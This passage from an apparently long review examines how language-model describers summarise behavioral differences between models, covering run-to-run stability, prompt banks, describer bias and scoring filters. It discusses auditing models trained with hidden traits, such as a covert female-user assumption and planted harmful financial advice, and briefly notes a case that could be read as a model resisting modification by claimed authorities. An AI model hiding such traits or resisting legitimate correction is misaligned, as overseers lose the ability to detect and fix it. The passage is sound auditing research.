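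That is true of the average score, but each run's average covers 600 descriptions and would hardly move even if the claims in them changed. If the three runs were unrelated draws from the same pool of descriptions, chance would produce a run effect of about 0.07% on average, more than the observed 0.02%. The 0.7% for planted traits has the same limitation, since chance would produce about 0.5% if the analysis used one recovery rate per trait and run.

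Pope and colleagues write that "each run produces unique hypotheses", which they say partly explains the 62.6% of the variance not accounted for by the intervention, the prompt bank or the run. They don't report how many claims the descriptions from different runs shared.

The number of validated descriptions was less stable than the average AUC. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over three runs:

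| Intervention | Persona: statements about personality and values (135 descriptions) | BOLD: openings of Wikipedia sentences (50) | TruthfulQA: questions about misconceptions (15) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 ± 2.5 | 25.3 ± 3.3 | 12.7 ± 1.7 |
| Knowledge editing | 41.0 ± 12 | 37.3 ± 3.4 | 12.7 ± 0.5 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10.0 ± 2.5 | 0.67 ± 0.9 |

For knowledge editing on the Persona prompts, the number of validated descriptions varied by 12 around a mean of 41, although their average AUC varied by only 0.007. Many of these descriptions were probably close to the pass mark. With 200 judgments per description and 41 of 135 passing, a description needs an AUC of about 0.59 to pass, and the standard error of an AUC is about 0.04. A description whose true AUC is 0.59 would pass about half the time, so the same description could be validated in one run and rejected in the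 next because the held-out outputs had changed. Reasoning distillation changed the model more, so more descriptions were well above the pass mark and the count was steadier.

Dunlap and colleagues list reproducibility among VibeCheck's limitations. They say repeated runs can produce different vibes and results, but they don't measure how different.

### Separating the sample from the describer's own randomness

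A new run usually changes more than the sampled conversations. In the planted-trait experiment, for example, the prompts changed, but the describer also wrote new descriptions. The descriptions would have varied somewhat even if the describer had read the same outputs.

*Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) shows how to separate the effect of repeating an analysis from the effect of changing the data, using a simpler task. Language model agents examined simulated data and decided whether investment returns were predictable. When the same agent analyzed identical data twice, its two conclusions disagreed 12% of the time for Opus, 15% for Sol and 20% for Terra. An exploratory analysis attributed 26% of the variance in Opus's decisions under fixed conditions to this kind of repetition, compared with 41% for Sol and 46% for Terra. The rest, which was more than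 half for each model, came from drawing a different sample of data.

The weaker Qwen3-32B was much less consistent. When the data contained a real effect that explained 1% of the variation in returns, its three runs all agreed on only 15% of the samples. These were yes-or-no decisions, and a model that writes descriptions can vary its answers in far more ways.

Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, found considerable variation in a task closer to ordinary research. They had six models analyze data under two prompting strategies and four temperature settings (temperature controls how random the model's word choices are), with ten runs of each combination. Even at temperature zero, some estimates led to different conclusions about the same question.

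A researcher could run the corresponding experiment on behavioral descriptions by giving the describer the same 20 outputs ten times, then ten new samples of 20, and comparing the claim overlap in each case. If the overlap were 0.50 with the same outputs and 0.45 with new ones, drawing more samples would help little more than rerunning the describer on the same outputs. If it were 0.90 and 0.45, most of the instability would come from the choice of sample. Nobody appears to have published this comparison.

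### Reading 10, 20 or 30 outputs

Pope and colleagues tested whether sample size matters by showing the describer 10, 20 or 30 of each model's responses to the Persona prompts, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. For reasoning distillation under the default settings, 114, 117 and 111 of the 135 descriptions were validated, and the average AUCs were 0.706, 0.702 and 0.712. For knowledge editing, the counts were 19, 9 and 16. They didn't rise with sample size, and they differed by no more than one would expect from repeating a run.

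Ten outputs therefore seem to be enough to find some difference that separates these models, but may not be enough to find a particular one. The chance of seeing a behavior with a frequency of 3.4% rises from 29% with 10 outputs to 65% with 30, but finding it would barely change the average AUC. Even with a perfect judge, a description that said only "gives harmful advice" would separate the models on 3.4% of the target's outputs and leave the rest tied, for an AUC of about 0.517. A describer could report more rare behaviors as its sample grew without raising the average AUC, and might even lower it.

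### Changing the prompt bank

A larger or repeated sample from the same prompt bank can't reveal a behavior that the bank doesn't elicit. The clearest example is the unlearned version of Llama 2. Pope and colleagues found no validated differences on the Persona prompts in any of the three runs, but an average of ten on BOLD, whose prompts ask the model to finish sentences from Wikipedia. There, the original model usually gave names, dates and other details, while the unlearned one more often left blanks, was vague or got facts wrong. None of the descriptions mentioned Harry Potter.

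The average AUC of all the Persona descriptions was 0.50, which is chance level, so the strict correction for testing 135 descriptions doesn't explain why no differences were validated on Persona. An auditor who used only the Persona bank would have reported no side effects. Repeating the audit would have given the same answer each time, so the result would have looked very stable.

Two prompt banks can also produce different true descriptions of the same models. On some Persona prompts, the model with ten edited facts talked about diagnoses and rating scales where the original gave personal, conversational answers. On BOLD prompts about entertainers, it described many of them as political figures connected with the Soviet Union or Albania. (One edit had changed the answer to a question about where a man lived when he died to Tirana, the Albanian capital.) The description of this second difference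 had an AUC of 0.877 on held-out prompts from its own context but only 0.555 on prompts from other contexts. Reporting it as a general habit of the edited model without saying what the prompts were about would be misleading.

Holding the descriptions fixed makes the effect of the conversations easier to isolate. Dunlap and colleagues used the same ten predefined axes to compare Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. A classifier based on those axes identified the model correctly 75.0% of the time on writing and chat prompts, but 65.9% on science, math and coding prompts. On the technical prompts, the models differed less in humor and emotional tone and more in logical rigor. A model that writes descriptions from mostly coding conversations might therefore mention humor less often.

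Prompts on some topics reveal unrelated traits more often than prompts on others. In the planted-trait experiment, Pope and colleagues found that descriptions named the planted trait in 95% of cases when the prompts were about wanting a large following, compared with 41% when they were about conservative politics. Prompts about the planted trait itself succeeded more than 99% of the time. Support for gun rights was named in only 46% of off-topic contexts, so a prompt bank without relevant prompts could easily understate it. But better prompts can't help much if the model hardly shows the trait. Gemini seems to have resisted the instruction to oppose LGBTQ rights, and only 10% of off-topic contexts revealed that opposition.

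### The gender assumption that nobody detected

Kempf and colleagues tested a harder case, a version of Gemma 2 9B trained in an earlier project to assume, without saying so, that the user is female. Neither of their two methods detected this assumption from 1,000 WildChat prompts. Both correctly detected that the retrained model gave shorter, less detailed answers and sometimes repeated itself or broke off, but the training wasn't meant to cause these changes.

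The training had worked, because the model did assume a female user on prompts such as "What should I wear to a wedding?" Kempf and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate how likely each of the 1,000 WildChat prompts was to elicit this assumption, and only 57 were well suited. They resampled those 57 prompts, taking 200 responses from each model, and had a judge look for signs that the response assumed a female user. The judge found such signs in less than 7% of each model's responses.

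If the assumption never appeared in answers to the other 943 prompts, it would appear in at most 0.4% of the answers to the whole bank (0.057 × 0.07). A describer would have to read about 750 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Seeing it still wouldn't reveal the training, because the original model made the assumption at least as often as the retrained one, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The result was similar on 513 highly rated prompts from a larger set of almost 20,000. More WildChat conversations would have given the describer more examples of the assumption, but no evidence that either model made it more often.

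Responses to the same prompt also vary. When asked for an article about staying safe in Morocco, the retrained model assumed a female reader in about 30% of its responses. The two methods had only one response per prompt, so the describer would usually have seen an answer without the assumption, even though this prompt was relatively good at revealing it.

### Larger samples and better prompts

Giving the describer more outputs is cheap compared with the rest of the procedure. At the prices Pope and colleagues report, writing and testing a description costs about 9 cents on average. On the Persona prompts, the describer's input of about 6,000 tokens cost less than a cent. Showing it 87 responses from each model instead of 20 would add roughly 2.5 cents per description, plus the cost of generating the extra responses.

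It's less clear that the describer would make good use of 87 responses from each model. About three of the target's responses would contain harmful advice, and the describer would have to notice them while also reading the other model's 87. The experiment with different sample sizes stopped at 30 and didn't measure whether the describer reported rare behaviors. The describer could instead take notes on one pair of responses at a time, as Kempf and colleagues do, so that the three harmful responses aren't hidden in a long prompt. This requires many more calls to the describer, and the later grouping step still has to keep a theme that occurs in only a few notes.

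Targeted prompts can save far more reading than any of the above. If a behavior occurs in 30% of responses to a well-chosen prompt, nine responses give a 95% chance of seeing it. In the gender example, the same chance requires about 750 responses to prompts from the general bank. Kempf and colleagues suggest that their methods might have detected the difference with prompts chosen to bring out gender assumptions.

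To write targeted prompts, someone has to suspect the behavior first, but describers are mainly used to find behaviors that nobody suspected. Pope and colleagues propose a partial solution for future work, in which the system starts with a broad bank of prompts and then adds more where the models seem to differ. This should help with differences that show up at least faintly in the first round, but two runs could end up exploring different subjects, as with VibeCheck's later rounds. A behavior's frequency on targeted prompts is also a poor guide to how often ordinary users would encounter it, so an auditor still needs a representative bank to estimate that.

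### Keeping only the claims that recur

Another remedy is to run the describer on many samples and keep only the claims that appear in a large enough share of the runs. Statisticians use a similar procedure to decide which of many variables matter. In *Stability Selection*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) proposed applying a selection method to many random subsamples, typically half the data each, and keeping the variables that it selects repeatedly. According to *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014), they recommend using about 100 subsamples and keeping the variables selected in more than a set share of them, with that threshold between 60% and 90%.

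The method comes with an upper limit on the expected number of false selections. If there are p candidate variables, the method selects q of them on average from each subsample, and the threshold is π, then

expected false selections ≤ q² / [(2π − 1) × p]

With 200 candidates, 10 selections per subsample and a threshold of 0.8, the limit is 100 / (0.6 × 200), or about 0.83. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 raises the limit to 2.5. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) describes a variant that splits the data into two halves and uses both, and the limit holds for any number of these pairs.

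The guarantee doesn't apply directly to behavioral descriptions. A describer can write any claim, so the number of possible claims, p, isn't fixed. A researcher could fix it by having the describer choose from a list of 200 claims, but the description would then miss anything not on the list. More seriously, the limit assumes that all irrelevant variables are equally likely to be selected. This is unlikely to hold for false claims, since a describer that mistakes confidence for accuracy would choose "more accurate" repeatedly, while other false claims might come up once. Keeping only the claims that recur removes errors caused by a particular sample, but not those the describer makes on every sample.

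Requiring claims to recur also filters out real but rare behaviors. With samples of 20 outputs, a describer would see the harmful advice in about half of its runs. Even if it mentioned the advice every time it saw it, the claim would reach a 60% threshold over 100 runs only about 3% of the time. If it mentioned the advice only half the times it saw it, the claim would recur in about 25% of runs and almost certainly be discarded. More runs would make this worse, because the observed rate would tend to be closer to the true rate, which is below the threshold. Larger samples would help, but even with 60 outputs per sample, a describer that mentioned the advice half the times it saw it would do so in only about 44% of runs.

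An auditor looking for side effects would probably do better to keep every claim and report how often each one recurred. *Language-Guided Hypotheses Generation for Sparse SMEFT Analyses* (2026) reports a language model's hypotheses about particle physics this way. Over 50 runs with different random seeds and wordings of the question, one hypothesis came up 45 times, while the less common ones came up at most five times. The underlying data didn't change, so these rates measure stability only across seeds and wordings, not across samples, but the same kind of table would work for claims about a target model.

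The auditor can then check the claims that seldom recur against a larger set of outputs. Ten runs with samples of 20 would have a 99.9% chance of including the harmful advice at least once, and a single mention would be enough to put the claim on the list. AUC would be a poor test of such a claim because it would be close to 0.5, but the auditor can count the outputs that show the behavior. All 17 cases that Kempf and colleagues found came from the retrained model. If both models had been equally likely to produce each case, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 131,000. At 9 cents per description, ten runs over 135 contexts would cost about $120, though keeping every claim would also mean testing many more claims and correcting for the number of tests.

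## What changes when the describing model or its instructions change

Two describers can write different descriptions of the same 20 outputs because each must choose which behaviors to mention and what to call them. Suppose the model being described tells a user with a rent dispute to see a lawyer. One describer might write "declines to give legal advice", and another might write "looks after the user's interests". A third might not mention the response because it would have given the same answer itself. Collecting more conversations won't settle these disagreements, because they come from the describers.

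### What the describer expects to find

A describer can name likely differences between language models before it reads any of their outputs. As a baseline for VibeCheck, Dunlap and colleagues asked GPT-4o for ten common ways in which two models' outputs can differ, without showing it any outputs. Its list included detail, formality, humor, conciseness and emotional tone.

GPT-4o also read real conversations in which users compared Llama 3 with GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus. About half of the ten axes it drew from them closely match axes on the list it wrote blind. Humor and formality are on both lists, for example, and "interactivity" on one is nearly the same as "engagement" on the other. The new axes include bold and italic type, personal pronouns and comments on ethics.

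One round of reading the conversations didn't improve on the blind list. A classifier identified which model wrote an output 72.1% of the time using the blind list, 68.7% using the axes from one round of reading, and 80.3% using the axes from three rounds. One round also did slightly worse than the blind list on technical prompts and on writing prompts.

The expected differences can still be real, since Llama 3 did turn out to be more humorous than the other two. But if two describers both report that a target is less formal, they may agree partly because they learned from similar text to look for formality. A simple control would be to ask each describer to list the differences it expects before it sees any outputs. If both describers later report the same difference, their agreement is weaker evidence about the target when both had listed that difference than when neither had.

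Describers may also differ in what they consider good or normal behavior. In *Report Cards* (2024), Yang, Cui and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet summarize models' strengths and weaknesses on particular topics, including its own. An appendix lists that target under an identifier for the older Claude 3 Sonnet, so the describer and the target may not have been exactly the same model. The prompts asked whether the target would accept changes that made it less helpful, harmless and honest. According to the resulting card, the target "consistently demonstrates unwavering commitment to its ethical principles" and refuses harmful proposals even when they seem to come from administrators.

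The card may well be accurate, but another describer could have read the same refusals and written that the target resists modification by people who claim authority over it. A safety team would react differently to the two versions. To test whether Claude describes its own answers more favorably, someone would have to give those answers to describers from other developers and compare the cards.

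The describing model's national perspective may also affect which behaviors it reports. When Pope and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with the version that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning traces, GPT-5 wrote that the distilled model sometimes adopts the Chinese government's framing, while the original is more centered on the United States. A model trained mainly on Chinese sources might have reported only the original's focus on the United States, or neither tendency.

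### Faults that the describer shares

A model that makes a certain kind of mistake may miss the same kind of mistake in the model it describes. Dunlap and colleagues suspected this when they compared VibeCheck's results with a list made by people. In an earlier project, 200 annotators had looked at answers to the same questions by humans and by GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, and reported ten characteristics. VibeCheck, with GPT-4o as the describer, found eight of them, including that GPT-3.5 was more formal, gave longer answers and showed less emotion.

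GPT-4o, the describing model, missed that GPT-3.5 sometimes makes up facts. It also missed that GPT-3.5 keeps to the literal question, while people change the subject or respond to what the questioner seems to mean. Dunlap and colleagues think GPT-4o probably missed these characteristics because both are weaknesses of GPT models themselves.

That is plausible, but there are other explanations. A made-up fact is hard to tell from a real one without checking it. The instruction also calls for axes on which a person could easily and reliably place an output, which would discourage any describer from proposing "makes up facts". GPT-4o also read at most 120 of the comparisons, in three rounds of 40, so it may have seen few clear examples.

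The count of eight is a matter of judgment. Dunlap and colleagues matched "includes disclaimers about advice limitations" with the annotators' observation that GPT-3.5 refuses questions outside its knowledge, and "cautious to give advice" with the observation that it shows less bias and harmful information. Without these two loose matches, GPT-4o would have found six of the ten characteristics. But its full list also has an axis from focusing strictly on the topic to adding irrelevant context, which is close to one of the characteristics counted as missed.

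Describers can notice false statements in some targets. In the study by Kempf and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash reported that both retrained models, one trained on risky financial advice and the other trained to assume a female user, made up facts more often than the originals. For the second model, the judge found the behavior on 26.5% of held-out prompts and attributed it to the retrained model in 72% of those cases. These models were small, so Gemini probably knew the correct answer to many of the questions they got wrong, which makes the result compatible with the suspicion about GPT-4o. Gemini was also the judge, so both the description and the test of it depend on what Gemini knows.

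To test directly whether a describer and a target share a blind spot, an experimenter could first ask the describer questions that it sometimes gets wrong. The experimenter would then show it the target's wrong answers, half to questions the describer had answered correctly and half to questions on which it had made the same error. If the describer reported the errors in the first half much more often, that would be good evidence of a shared blind spot. Using two describers would help only if they made different mistakes.

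### Replacing the describer while the data stay the same

In early work on describing text collections, Zhong and colleagues compared a larger and a smaller version of GPT-3 as describers, and the larger one came close to the human description more often. This comparison measures how often each version found a known answer, but there is no single known answer when describing a target model.

Pope and colleagues tried three judges but only one describer, GPT-5. Their evidence that average scores hardly change between runs therefore applies to GPT-5, and we can infer little from it about what another describer would have written.

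Doda, Javaji and Zhu (2025) varied the describing model in *VERBA*, but the models being described were small classifiers rather than language models. Each classifier assigned rows of a table, such as a patient's age and glucose level, to categories. They paired classifiers whose accuracy differed by at most 5 percentage points but which disagreed on a substantial share of the rows. They then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B a sample of rows with both classifiers' answers, and asked each model to describe how the classifiers differed.

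To score a description, they gave it to Llama 3.3 70B with new rows and one classifier's answers, and had Llama predict the other classifier's answers. Llama evaluated every describer's descriptions, so differences in the scores should mostly reflect the descriptions, although Llama may predict better from the ones it wrote itself.

For pairs of simple linear classifiers that disagreed on 20% to 25% of the rows in a dataset called Blood, Gemini's descriptions did best, slightly ahead of GPT-4o's and Claude's. With Gemini's descriptions, Llama correctly predicted 64% of the disagreements and 83% of the agreements, or about 79% of all rows. It could have scored 75% to 80% without any description by assuming that the two classifiers always agreed. Its accuracy on the disagreements is more informative, because that strategy would score zero on them.

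The small gap between describers is weak evidence that the choice of describer doesn't matter. Only about 78 rows could be scored on Blood, and the classifiers disagreed on fewer than 20 of them, so the 64% figure had a spread of 13 points. Every describer also had instructions to look for the values at which each classifier changes its answer and the columns that matter most, while a describer of chat transcripts has much more freedom. And similar scores don't show that the describers made the same claims, since one could have written about age and another about glucose.

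Giving the describer more information had a clearer effect than switching to a different describer. Adding a text version of each tree's structure to the prompt raised overall accuracy on pairs of decision trees to 90%, from at most 80% without it. A language model's structure can't be summarized as compactly, but the result suggests that the prompt's contents can matter as much as the choice of describer.

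Other related tasks give reason to expect larger differences. On one task in the gene-selection study discussed earlier, each model gave the same list in every run, but the lists differed between models. Behavioral descriptions might differ in the same way, with one describing model writing "more cautious" in every run and another writing "less helpful".

All of these describers are at least a year old. The most recent is the August 2025 version of GPT-5, and those that Doda and colleagues compared are older. Newer models may detect more, especially errors that GPT-4o couldn't. But if developers train their models on similar data, the models could also share more biases, which would make agreement between them less informative.

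### How abstractly the difference is described

Two descriptions can report the same behavior at such different levels of abstraction that they look unrelated. For example, one method described the tables in the Gemini preview as organized information, and the other described them as pipe and hyphen characters. Kempf and colleagues had three language models rate how abstract each description was from 1 to 5 and averaged the ratings. They consider it too specific to say that a model uses the pipe character more often, and too abstract to say that it gives better responses. The description of organized information scored 3.0, and the one about characters scored 1.33.

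Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote both descriptions, so the contrast comes from its inputs, which were notes about pairs of answers in one method and examples of text that activated a feature in the other. Examples of tables all contain pipes and hyphens, so a description based on them can easily be about punctuation. A third method in the same study identified the individual tokens on which the two models' predictions differed most, and these were also mainly formatting.

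The two methods also described more serious behavior differently. For the model trained on risky financial advice, the method based on notes produced the description "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful". One description from the feature-based method mentioned advice "presented as a simplified or overly confident solution". Another said that the model used more connecting words, such as "as" and "or", in sentences that encourage harmful actions. A reader looking for dangerous behavior could easily overlook the description about overconfidence, and the one about connecting words mentions the encouragement of harmful actions only as context for a grammatical detail.

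Each method also found things the other didn't. Only the notes-based method reported that the retrained model gave much shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496 for the original. Only the feature-based method reported that the retrained model recommended aggressive strategies for rapid growth, which is closer to the subject of the training data. An auditor who changed methods between two releases could mistake differences between the methods for changes in the model.

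More abstract descriptions are probably easier to reproduce. Suppose a target uses more tables, headings and bold type than the comparison model, and a describer mentions one formatting difference per run. If it always writes "more structured formatting", every pair of runs agrees. If it picks one of the three specific features at random, two runs agree a third of the time, even though it detected the same differences in every run. The abstract description is more stable because it omits which features differ, so researchers comparing the stability of two describers should check that their descriptions are similarly abstract.

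Shortening a description can also change its score. Pope and colleagues wrote short summaries of 12 of GPT-5's descriptions by hand and had the judge score them too. The average AUC fell from 0.71 for the originals to 0.68 for the summaries, and nine of the 12 summaries scored lower than their originals. Most of the individual changes were small enough to be due to chance. The largest drop was for a description based on prompts about narcissism. GPT-5's original said that the distilled model reasons step by step, defines terms and brings in cultural ideas such as the Chinese Dream, while the other model inserts personality tests and song quotes. The summary kept the step-by-step analysis but left out most of the details, and the AUC fell from 0.900 to 0.746.

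Instructions can push a describer toward more general or more specific descriptions. From its second round on, VibeCheck prompts GPT-4o to find finer distinctions within the axes it has already found. For example, if "enthusiasm" is on the list, the prompt gives the use of exclamation points as a possible new axis. A describer that reports exclamation points in the third round may therefore be following this suggestion, and might have written "more enthusiastic" if it had seen the same outputs in the first round.

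### Telling the describer to avoid themes it has covered

Pope and colleagues tested the effect of one instruction. Their pipeline uses GPT-5 to write a description for each of many contexts. Without guidance, GPT-5 tends to report the most obvious difference repeatedly. For example, a model trained on reasoning traces talks more abstractly about almost everything, so GPT-5 could accurately report this in nearly every context.

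To prevent this, the pipeline counts the descriptions that pass a provisional test. After the first ten, it sorts the existing descriptions into at most five groups by their embeddings, takes the most central description from each group, and has GPT-5 summarize the themes. It adds this summary to the prompt for later contexts, with an instruction to focus on other features. It updates the summary after every ten further passes.

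They ran the pipeline with and without this instruction on the Persona prompts, at three sample sizes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. There were 135 descriptions each time.

| Intervention and responses read from each model | Validated without the instruction | Validated with it | Average AUC without it | Average AUC with it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reasoning distillation, 10 | 128 | 114 | 0.755 | 0.706 |
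| Reasoning distillation, 20 | 124 | 117 | 0.755 | 0.702 |
| Reasoning distillation, 30 | 125 | 111 | 0.756 | 0.712 |
| Knowledge editing, 10 | 25 | 19 | 0.540 | 0.536 |
| Knowledge editing, 20 | 18 | 9 | 0.538 | 0.521 |
| Knowledge editing, 30 | 29 | 16 | 0.536 | 0.526 |

The instruction lowered the number of validated descriptions in all six comparisons. If it had no effect and the comparisons were independent, they would all go the same way only about 3% of the time. For reasoning distillation, AUC also dropped by about 0.05, far more than it differed between repeated runs in the main experiments, so the instruction almost certainly had an effect there.

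The evidence for knowledge editing is much weaker. The count in the main experiments varied by 12 between identical runs, which is more than the fall from 18 to 9. The instruction may also have been used very little, since the pipeline adds it only after ten descriptions have provisionally passed. In the run that ended with nine validated descriptions, the pipeline may have added it late or only once.

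With the instruction, the validated descriptions shared slightly fewer words, which raised the diversity score from about 0.88 to 0.90 for reasoning distillation and from 0.90 to 0.91 for knowledge editing. Pope and colleagues conclude that the instruction gives broader coverage but somewhat weaker descriptions. That is likely, but the score measures only wording, and GPT-5 could lower the overlap by describing the same themes in different words. Counting the distinct claims in each set would be a better test.

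VibeCheck's instruction to look for axes not already on the list seems to have had the opposite effect. The classifier's accuracy rose from 68.7% to 80.3% over three rounds. The two results are compatible because Pope and colleagues average the scores of individual descriptions, while Dunlap and colleagues measure how well the whole set of axes works together. A less obvious difference will usually separate the models less well on its own, but it can still improve the set if it separates outputs that the other axes don't. In later rounds, Dunlap and colleagues also show GPT-4o the items that the classifier got wrong, so the improvement isn't due to the instruction alone. The gains ran out after three to five rounds.

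The instruction also changes what a reader can learn from repetition. A claim that appears in 100 of 135 contexts without the instruction is probably true of the target quite generally, but with the instruction the same claim might appear in the first ten and then mostly disappear because the prompt discouraged repeating it. An auditor who wants to know the main difference between two models should turn the instruction off, and one looking for less obvious side effects should probably leave it on. Comparing a run that used the instruction with one that didn't would make the describer look less stable than it is.

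### Writing the description in one pass or in stages

The describer can revise one description as it reads more of the target model's answers, instead of being asked for new themes. Yang and colleagues compared this with giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet all the answers at once. They say the one-pass descriptions were reasonable but tended to be too general and miss finer points.

Their staged method starts with a list of aspects to evaluate. Claude reads a small set of questions and answers and writes a temporary summary, which the program appends to the existing card. If the combined text would exceed a length limit, Claude merges the two instead. The process then repeats with another set of questions. Cards written this way can be specific. One describes Llama 3 70B as having a solid understanding of Newton's laws but making mistakes when identifying pairs of opposing forces.

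Yang and colleagues tested the cards in two ways. In one test, another model received two cards and two targets' answers to a short quiz, and had to match each card to the right answers. In the other, a judge used the cards to decide which of two targets was stronger, and the researchers checked whether the resulting ranking agreed with one based on the answers themselves. They used exam questions in high school mathematics, physics and chemistry, and in machine learning. On most of these topics, the staged cards did better than the one-pass cards on both tests.

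The final staged cards also did better than the first-stage cards on every topic, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of revising, because the final cards also draw on many more answers. The comparison with one-pass cards is fairer because the one-pass method had access to all the answers, but the staged method still uses many more calls to Claude and gives it several chances to record a detail.

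These results don't show which method is more stable. A one-pass card that says only "good at algebra, weaker at probability" might come out nearly the same every time. A staged card depends on the order of the question sets, because the program can drop or blur an early observation when it merges summaries. The aspects in the initial list may also influence everything that follows. A simple check would be to run the staged method ten times on the same answers in different orders and compare the claims.

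### Rewording the instruction

The changes so far were deliberate, made to get different themes or finer detail. A describer might also respond to changes that shouldn't matter, such as "list the differences" instead of "describe how these differ". The closest evidence comes from studies in which language models label or rate texts. Liu compared labels under 20 equivalent instructions, and the same design could measure the effect on descriptions. Messing found that rewording moved different judges' safety ratings in different directions, so testing only one describer wouldn't be enough.

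It's hard to say how far this applies to behavioral descriptions. A labeler chooses from a fixed set of answers, so in a clear case any reasonable wording of the instructions should lead to the same one. Rewording can change a description in more ways, because the describer chooses both what to mention and how to phrase it. But most instructions would probably lead a describer to mention a difference as large as 68 versus 496 tokens per answer.

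Minor phrases in the published prompts could easily affect the claims. Pope and colleagues tell GPT-5 to highlight differences "grounded in the specific details of the texts". This should discourage vague statements, but it also encourages GPT-5 to report details that happened to be in the sample. According to one validated description of the model trained to forget Harry Potter, the original model focuses on Guitar Hero and Western musicians, while the retrained one turns to legal gossip and K-pop. The description's AUC was 0.572 in its own context and 0.519 in others. A second sample of 20 responses would probably have contained different musicians and games, leading to a different description. An instruction to report only patterns that occur in several responses might prevent this, but it would also filter out rare behaviors.

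The required format also affects the description. In early trials, Yang and colleagues tried separate fields for the target's strengths and weaknesses under each heading. A describer that has to fill in a weakness will usually find one, even if the target made no serious mistakes. The researchers chose a simpler list of headings with a short text under each because it best balanced brevity and information.

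Liu's design would work for descriptions with little modification. A researcher would write 20 versions of the describer's instruction that ask for the same thing, show the describer the same outputs with each version, and compare the claims in all 190 pairs of descriptions. Rerunning one version 20 times would show how much of the disagreement comes from the describer's own randomness. To catch the pattern Messing found, the researcher would need to repeat this with at least one other describer. At Pope and colleagues' prices, generating each description costs about 4 cents, so 40 descriptions from each of two describers would cost a few dollars for a single context. Matching the claims would add to that, but expense can't be the main obstacle.

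## Why descriptions tend to report style and length

A describer may list one large difference in length several times under different names. When Dunlap and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's answers with people's, three of VibeCheck's ten leading differences were that GPT-3.5's answers were longer and more informative, more thorough and detailed, and more comprehensive. Human annotators had covered all three in one remark, that GPT-3.5's answers are longer and more detailed.

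To prevent repetition, VibeCheck's prompt for shortening its list of axes tells GPT-4o to look for axes that convey the same information, and gives level of detail as an example. Even so, the full list has both a "conciseness" axis, which runs from lengthy to short, and a "response length" axis, which runs from short to long.

Style here means how an answer is written, including its length, layout and tone, and content means what it claims, recommends or refuses to do. The two overlap, since an answer full of caveats differs in both. The ten axes that GPT-4o wrote without reading any outputs are mostly about style, such as detail, formality and conciseness, and none concerns a particular opinion, subject or kind of mistake. Identifying the model with these axes was still 3.4 percentage points more accurate than with axes written after one round of reading. With 839 test items, each accuracy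 figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so that lead could be due to chance, and one round of reading did about as well as guessing the usual stylistic differences. The gain of almost 12 points after three rounds is too large to be due to chance.

Descriptions don't always mention length. In the three-round comparison of Llama 3 with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, seven of the ten axes are about tone, formatting or ways of addressing the reader, and none is about length. When Dunlap and colleagues compared how GPT-4o and Llama 405B explain math problems, all five axes were about presentation, including three about the explanation's length or detail. There were fewer differences in content to report in that comparison because they had kept only the questions that both models answered correctly.

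### How style gets into the description

Descriptions probably tend to report style and length mainly because those differences show up most often. Every answer has a length and a layout, but a model can express a view on gun control only when the subject comes up. For the Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the judge in the study by Kempf and colleagues found a difference in brevity on 82.6% of held-out prompts and harmful advice on 3.4%. A describer that read 20 pairs of answers would, on average, see the difference in brevity in about 17 of them and harmful advice in fewer than one.

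Style can also be very consistent when a model answers the same prompt again. Kempf and colleagues looked for points in a response where two versions of Gemini differed most in what they were likely to write next, and generated 20 continuations from each version. At one such point, in a reply to a request for an anniversary message, all 20 of the preview version's continuations used a heading and all 20 of the stable version's used bold text. The Gemma model trained to assume a female user did so in only about 30% of its answers to one relatively suitable prompt. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because the method for choosing these points favors places where each version's next words are highly predictable.

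Describers do report content when it is common enough. The traits that Pope and colleagues planted were mostly interests, ambitions and beliefs, and the instruction to show them applied to every response. GPT-5 named the planted trait in 65% of contexts unrelated to it. But GPT-5 also had instructions to prefer content to style, so we can't tell how much of this result was due to the trait's frequency.

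The tests that decide which descriptions to keep favor common differences too. VibeCheck's separability score is the average verdict over all pairs of outputs, where a pair counts as 1 if the described model is higher on the axis, −1 if the other model is, and 0 if there is no difference. Suppose a description applies to a share f of the pairs, and picks the right model in a share a of those. Then

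separability = f × a − f × (1 − a) = f × (2a − 1)

Kempf and colleagues derive this expression to show the problem with using a single score, which is that very different behaviors can score the same. A behavior that occurs in 10% of pairs and always comes from the right model scores 0.10, and so does one that applies to every pair but identifies the right model only 55% of the time. The following table shows separability scores calculated with the formula from some of their results. The last column gives three language models' ratings of how interesting each description is, on a scale from 1 to 5.

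| Description | Share of prompts where it applies | Right model when it applies | Separability | Interest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Retrained Qwen: shorter answers | 82.6% | 94.2% | 0.73 | 1.67 |
| Retrained Qwen: wrong or made-up facts | 39.1% | 71.3% | 0.17 | 3.33 |
| Retrained Qwen: harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% | 0.03 | 2.67 |
| Gemini preview: headings and distinct sections | 87.4% | 70.0% | 0.35 | 1.00 |
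| Gemini preview: tables | 11.4% | 96.5% | 0.11 | 1.00 |

VibeCheck discards any axis that scores below 0.05, so it would have discarded the harmful advice even if GPT-4o had noticed it and the judges had made no mistakes. This is a calculation from another study's figures, since nobody reports running VibeCheck on these models, but it shows that a filter can remove an important difference because it is rare.

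Selecting descriptions by AUC has a similar effect. The Persona statements come with an older test that measures how likely a model is to agree with each one. Reasoning distillation changed the probability of agreeing with narcissistic statements by only about 0.04, but the description for that context had an AUC of 0.900. The distilled model had started analyzing the statements step by step, while the original answered bluntly and digressed into anecdotes. For statements against LGBTQ rights, the probability of agreement fell by 0.32, but the AUC was lower, at 0.731. Pope and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two measures (below 0.02), so a high AUC did not indicate that the model's stated views had changed.

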